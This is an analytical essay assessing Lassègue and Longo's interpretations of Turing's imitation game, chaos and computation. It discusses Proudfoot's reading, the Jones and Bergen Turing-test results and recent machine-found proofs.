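Lassègue treats Turing's death as suicide and as a consequence of the trial. The coroner found that Turing had killed himself with cyanide, but nobody tested the half-eaten apple beside his bed, and his hormone treatment had ended more than a year before. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that the evidence is inconclusive and that Turing may have accidentally inhaled cyanide from the chemical apparatus he kept at home. His mother also believed it was an accident. Suicide is still the official finding and may well be correct, but it offers little support for an interpretation of a paper he wrote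 in 1950.

Lassègue reads other parts of Turing's life in a similar way. In the CNRS issue, he traces Turing's vocation to the death of Christopher Morcom, a school friend whose scientific future Turing felt bound to live out. Lassègue thinks the idea that a program can be separated from the machine that runs it began with this response to Morcom's death. Turing's short essay for Morcom's mother, in which he speculated that a spirit finds a new body after the old one dies, is some evidence for a connection. Lassègue also imagines Turing near the end of his life, his body altered by hormones, wondering whether he had been wrong to think that the mind could do without a particular body, though no document records such a thought.

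Shortly before his trial, Turing did connect his arrest with his views on machines. He wrote to his friend Norman Routledge that people might one day argue that Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, and therefore machines do not think. He feared the scandal would discredit his argument, which is different from having designed the argument to hide behind.

In hindsight, the game suits the life of a man who had to watch what he said, but that doesn't show Turing meant it to, because we choose the resemblances knowing what happened in 1952. Without the burglary that year, the 1950 paper would be exactly the same, and nobody would compare the game to a police interview. A letter or draft from around 1950 that linked the game to his own position would be evidence that he did intend the resemblance, but Longo and Lassègue don't cite one.

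### Whether the three phases hold

The phases match the order in which Turing published, but they are far too neat as a history of his interests. By Lassègue's own account in the CNRS issue, Turing became interested in growth at the age of ten, through a children's book that explained how an embryo develops by the laws of physics and chemistry. His interest in machines also did not end in 1952. He took part in the BBC discussion while the morphogenesis paper was with the Royal Society, and the bibliography of Lassègue's 1996 paper lists articles by Turing on computers and games from 1953 and on unsolvable problems from 1954.

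The best evidence that Turing changed direction within a few months of the paper on the game is his letter of 8 February 1951 to the physiologist J. Z. Young. Dawes quotes him telling Young that he was not currently working on the brain, but on his mathematical theory of embryology. He explained that embryology was "yielding more easily to treatment", which suggests he had not lost faith in mechanism. He added that the two problems were connected, because an embryo has to be able to grow whatever structure the brain has. This connection fits the three-phase scheme less well than it fits Lassègue's 2004 article, which argued that Turing, in explaining how forms settle, was also trying to explain how a mental act comes about.

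The claim that Turing put himself in the place of what he studied also gets weaker for his later work. It works well for 1936, because he knew from experience what it is like to calculate. It is plausible for 1950, when he wrote answers for a man pretending to be a woman and for a witness who may be a machine. But in 1952 he viewed the embryo from outside, proposing to proceed "as with a physical theory" by defining the state of the system and working out how it changes from one moment to the next.

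## What the reading implies for the claim that machines think

In section 5 of the 1950 paper, Turing remarks that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He considers the absence of such effects an essential property of discrete-state machines. Eleven pages later he writes that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in the information about the size of a neuron's incoming impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one.

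The first of these two passages describes deterministic unpredictability, in which exact laws govern a system but errors too small to measure grow until prediction fails. Longo and Lassègue would like to rename the butterfly effect the "electron effect", because Turing published his example more than ten years before the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the phenomenon known. From the second passage they conclude that Turing's paper superimposes two contradictory theses, that a discrete model like a computer can describe the mind and that it cannot. They also conclude that computation in general is a form of writing that gives us access only to what is formal and discrete in phenomena, so we shouldn't mistake it for the nature of those phenomena.

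### An error in the fifteenth decimal

They illustrate unpredictability with the logistic function, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. They write that a difference in the fifteenth decimal place radically changes the results after about fifty repetitions. They don't give the coefficient, although the outcome depends heavily on it. In *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"*, Longo uses 4, so that x becomes 4x(1 − x).

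The claim is right for that value, and school trigonometry is enough to check it. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²2θ. Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it.

| Steps | Growth of the error | Error in the angle (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | about 10³ | about 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | about 10¹² | about 10⁻³ |
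| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.1 |

Since x runs through its whole range when the angle changes by about 1.6, an error of 1.1 leaves practically no information about x. With a coefficient of 2, every starting value strictly between 0 and 1 converges to one half, and the errors shrink toward zero.

A computer running this rule also departs from the true values after about fifty steps, because it rounds. But it rounds the same way every time, so it prints the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, whereas nobody can start a river or a pendulum twice from exactly the same state.

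Longo thinks Turing was mistaken to write that reasonably accurate knowledge of a discrete-state machine at one moment gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. That is false if the machine is computing the logistic function and we know its starting number to only fourteen places. Turing may have been thinking of voltages and the positions of wheels, where a slight deviation leaves the machine in the same state. Either way, a digital machine can be arbitrarily sensitive to its input. It differs from the brain in that it can repeat itself exactly, which is a narrower difference than Longo and Lassègue's use of the avalanche suggests.

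### Turing's choice of values for pi

The sentence about the nervous system opens an objection that Turing goes on to reject. He grants that a discrete-state machine must differ from a continuous one, but says the interrogator can't take advantage of the difference under the conditions of the game. His example is the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked by continuous motion. It would give a roughly correct answer if asked for the value of pi. A digital computer couldn't predict that exact answer, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

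The strongest objection to the reading is that Turing could hold both theses without contradiction, because one is about nerves and the other is about typed answers. Longo had put this better in 2002, writing on his own, when he said that Turing's machine is not presented as a model of the brain and can only try to deceive an observer.

In the 2002 article, Longo also looks for a way to tell a physical system from a computer simulating it. A double pendulum started twice from what looks like the same position follows different paths, while the computer repeats the same path. This test fails if the programmer adds chance, as Turing did with pi, and Longo admits that for the most chaotic systems, such as dice, no known method would tell the two apart. He turns instead to turbulent rivers. Random disturbances in a simulation may break up a whirlpool in a way that no real river would, and an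 expert could notice.

An interrogator who reads only typed sentences has no whirlpools to look at. For human players, Longo suggests in a footnote asking a thousand questions and repeating them the next day. A person will word the answers differently but keep the same meaning. But a machine with a record of the first day's conversation is also in a different state on the second day. Chatbots also have Turing's own remedy built in. *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations* explains that a large language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program then picks at random among the likelier ones. This is the trick with pi applied to words, even if, as Longo complains, the companies added the randomness to give an illusion of creativity.

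### Imitating and modelling

Longo and Lassègue's best answer to Turing is that imitating a system is different from modelling it. Modelling a system means stating the laws it follows, and observation can show that the model is wrong. An imitation only has to produce the right sort of output. We learn nothing about how a differential analyser works from a computer that imitates it by picking from five values of pi, and we may learn equally little about brains from a machine that wins the imitation game. This answer should be decisive against inferring from a successful game that the brain is a digital computer.

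Turing's example also helps with the question of whether modelling a brain matters to thinking. The computer that chooses among five values hasn't calculated pi. Another computer might calculate it by adding up a series, which is also nothing like how a differential analyser works. Neither computer models the analyser, but the second really calculates pi, while the first only appears to. So the fact that a machine doesn't model a brain doesn't settle whether it thinks or only seems to.

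To close the gap, Longo and Lassègue would need to show that thinking depends on differences too fine to measure. Sensitivity to such differences isn't enough, since a double pendulum has it and doesn't think. Longo stresses how well living things stabilise what is unstable, and he suggests that the brain becomes less stable when its ties to the body weaken, as in dreams. If so, thought may depend instead on keeping small fluctuations under control, which would help Lassègue's case for the body but weaken the case from continuity. An experiment would be more telling, and it would supply the missing premise if it showed that rounding the signals in nervous tissue to a fixed number of levels destroys someone's ability to reason, however fine the levels.

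### Computation as writing

Near the end of the 1950 paper, Turing compares a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. He adds in brackets that mechanism and writing are, from his point of view, "almost synonymous". Lassègue and Longo discussed this remark in *What is Turing's Comparison between Mechanism and Writing Worth?* (2012), and in 2020 they explained the "almost". They think the two would be fully synonymous if physical unpredictability, which affects even computers, could be eliminated. Turing doesn't give this reason. He is discussing how to teach a machine, and he may only have meant that a computer stores its instructions in the same way as its data, so that writing in the notebook adds mechanism.

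But the thesis doesn't depend on that word. A program is a string of signs that transforms other strings of signs, which may themselves be programs. In *L'empire numérique*, Lassègue and Longo call the digital above all a form of alphabetic writing that mostly rewrites. They know that neural networks rely on continuous mathematics, including differential equations, but point out that a computer still has to encode all of it in 0s and 1s. People conclude from the success of this encoding that everything is code, from intelligence to the embryo. Lassègue and Longo see no reason to turn a technique of writing into a theory of what exists, though they praise the technique's use in medical diagnosis and climate forecasting.

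Following Clarisse Herrenschmidt, Longo and Lassègue count three revolutions in Western writing: the alphabet for languages, coined money for numbers, and now code. The Greek alphabet recorded vowels as well as consonants, so a reader could sound out a word without first working out its meaning. They think this began to make reading mechanical, and that twentieth-century logic did the same for writing.

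Longo and Lassègue argue that believers in universal computation leave out measurement. We attach numbers and letters to nature by measuring it, always with some margin of error, but nature itself isn't written in them. A planet doesn't solve a differential equation in order to move. They direct this argument at Stephen Wolfram, who can imagine a universe that operates like a Turing machine, and at Gregory Chaitin, who describes life as evolving software. They ask whether the fundamental constants of physics are computable numbers in Turing's sense, and say they are still waiting for an answer.

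Turing's paper contains better support for their argument than they use. He writes that, strictly speaking, there are no discrete-state machines, since "everything really moves continuously", but that it is useful to think of some machines this way. So Turing, too, treats discreteness as part of a useful description.

But the same sentence limits what the reading implies about thinking. A computer is a continuous physical object, like a brain, and the question is whether that object could think while running a program. If computation is writing, a mind can't simply be a program, any more than a storm can be a set of equations, but it doesn't follow that a machine running a program has no mind.

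In *L'Intelligence artificielle, technologie de la vision numérique du monde*, Lassègue (2019) hypothesizes that the aim of artificial intelligence is to confirm the alphabetic and numerical vision of the world that computing spreads. This may well describe the field's ambitions, but systems built by people with a mistaken philosophy can still work.

### Intelligence in the eye of the interrogator

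The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also denies that Turing thought of the mind as a computation, for almost the opposite reason. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot 2020) starts from Turing's 1948 report, where he calls intelligence an "emotional" concept. How far we regard something as intelligent, he wrote, depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot compares this with a theory of colour on which an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. The words "in the actual world" exclude imaginary machines that look up every answer in an impossibly large table.

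Her account explains some features of the game that otherwise look odd. Someone interested only in the machine's behaviour could set it a series of tasks, with no deception and no human rival. Turing instead measures how interrogators respond. In the 1952 broadcast he also said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding it as thinking and see it as "unimaginative donkey-work".

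Both remarks, though, are about what we *regard* as intelligent. A doctor's training affects which patients she regards as ill, but it doesn't make them ill. Proudfoot's reading requires Turing to have meant more than this, and there is little evidence that he did.

She disagrees with Lassègue and Longo about the brain, pointing out that Turing called it a digital computing machine in 1947, three years before the sentence they emphasise. In her view, he thought that the brain computes but that whether it thinks depends partly on an observer. Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024), in *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?*, find both mechanist and non-mechanist sides to his work, which seems safer than classing him as only one or the other.

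### What a pass would show

Machines can now do what Turing forecast. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with three players. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were students in San Diego and paid volunteers online. In some games, the researchers told the model to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

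| System | Told to play a character | Interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 playing a persona were right in only 27 per cent of games, far below the 70 per cent Turing forecast. Someone guessing would be right half the time. Jones and Bergen did not have men pose as women, so they could compare the machine only with chance, and not with a man's success at posing as a woman, which is the standard in Turing's opening section.

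On Lassègue's reading, the goal is for the players to become indistinguishable, and GPT-4.5 missed it by being chosen as the human too often. If interrogators choose the machine 73 per cent of the time, the two conversations must differ in some way, and anyone who reversed their verdicts would correctly identify the machine 73 per cent of the time. LLaMa, at 56 per cent, came closer to Lassègue's goal. Under Turing's own measure, a machine does not do worse by being chosen more often than the human.

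Lassègue mainly argues that the game assumes the split between body and mind that formalists want it to prove. This argument doesn't depend on the scores, because the game would still assume the split if every interrogator were wrong. He would therefore take a pass as evidence that a machine can produce convincing text, but not as evidence about whether thought needs a body. So a pass doesn't refute his position, but he also couldn't have cited a failure in support of it.

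The table does support his distrust of the game in another way. GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent when it played a character and 36 per cent when it didn't, and ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which could do far more. The game seems to measure how human a player sounds over five minutes. That is awkward for Proudfoot, because if these were average interrogators in an unrestricted game, GPT-4.5 would have a strong claim to think when it was in character and a much weaker one when it wasn't.

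### Machines and mathematical invention

The chapter on the new artificial intelligence in *L'empire numérique* contrasts emergence with the production of novelty. The detailed claims about mathematics that follow are Longo's alone, from his chapter in the volume edited by Alombert and colleagues. He compares a language model's output to a hurricane or a cloud, whose shape may be new and unpredictable without being creative. He thinks human novelty comes from bodies that have a history and take risks, as when a jazz singer changes a few notes of a standard in front of an audience.

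He then writes that every new proof requires new concepts and structures. He adds that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, because these require longer connections than current programming methods allow, and perhaps longer than any method could.

The second claim was doubtful from the start, since chatbots had been writing out the classic proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational. Longo could reply that they had read that proof somewhere, but he can't say this about the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had left open for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that builds a counterexample, so the answer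 is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* in *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), an internal model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. Two months earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) had refuted the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced that proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

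The counterexample forces Longo either to accept that a machine has invented new concepts or to give up the claim that every new proof needs them. He can fairly say that people invented Hilbert spaces and asked the question, but that would also be true if a human mathematician had answered it. The theorems of the 1930s don't help him either, because they don't rule out a machine settling a particular question.

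The distinction between imitating and modelling also matters less here, because a machine can sound like a person without being one, but a proof that is correct at every step is a proof no matter who or what found it. Lassègue, who has not himself made Longo's claims about proofs, could accept the result and say that the machine handled signs without understanding them, as the proof checker did. He would then have to explain what understanding adds to the discovery of a proof, since on that account the machine found one without understanding anything.
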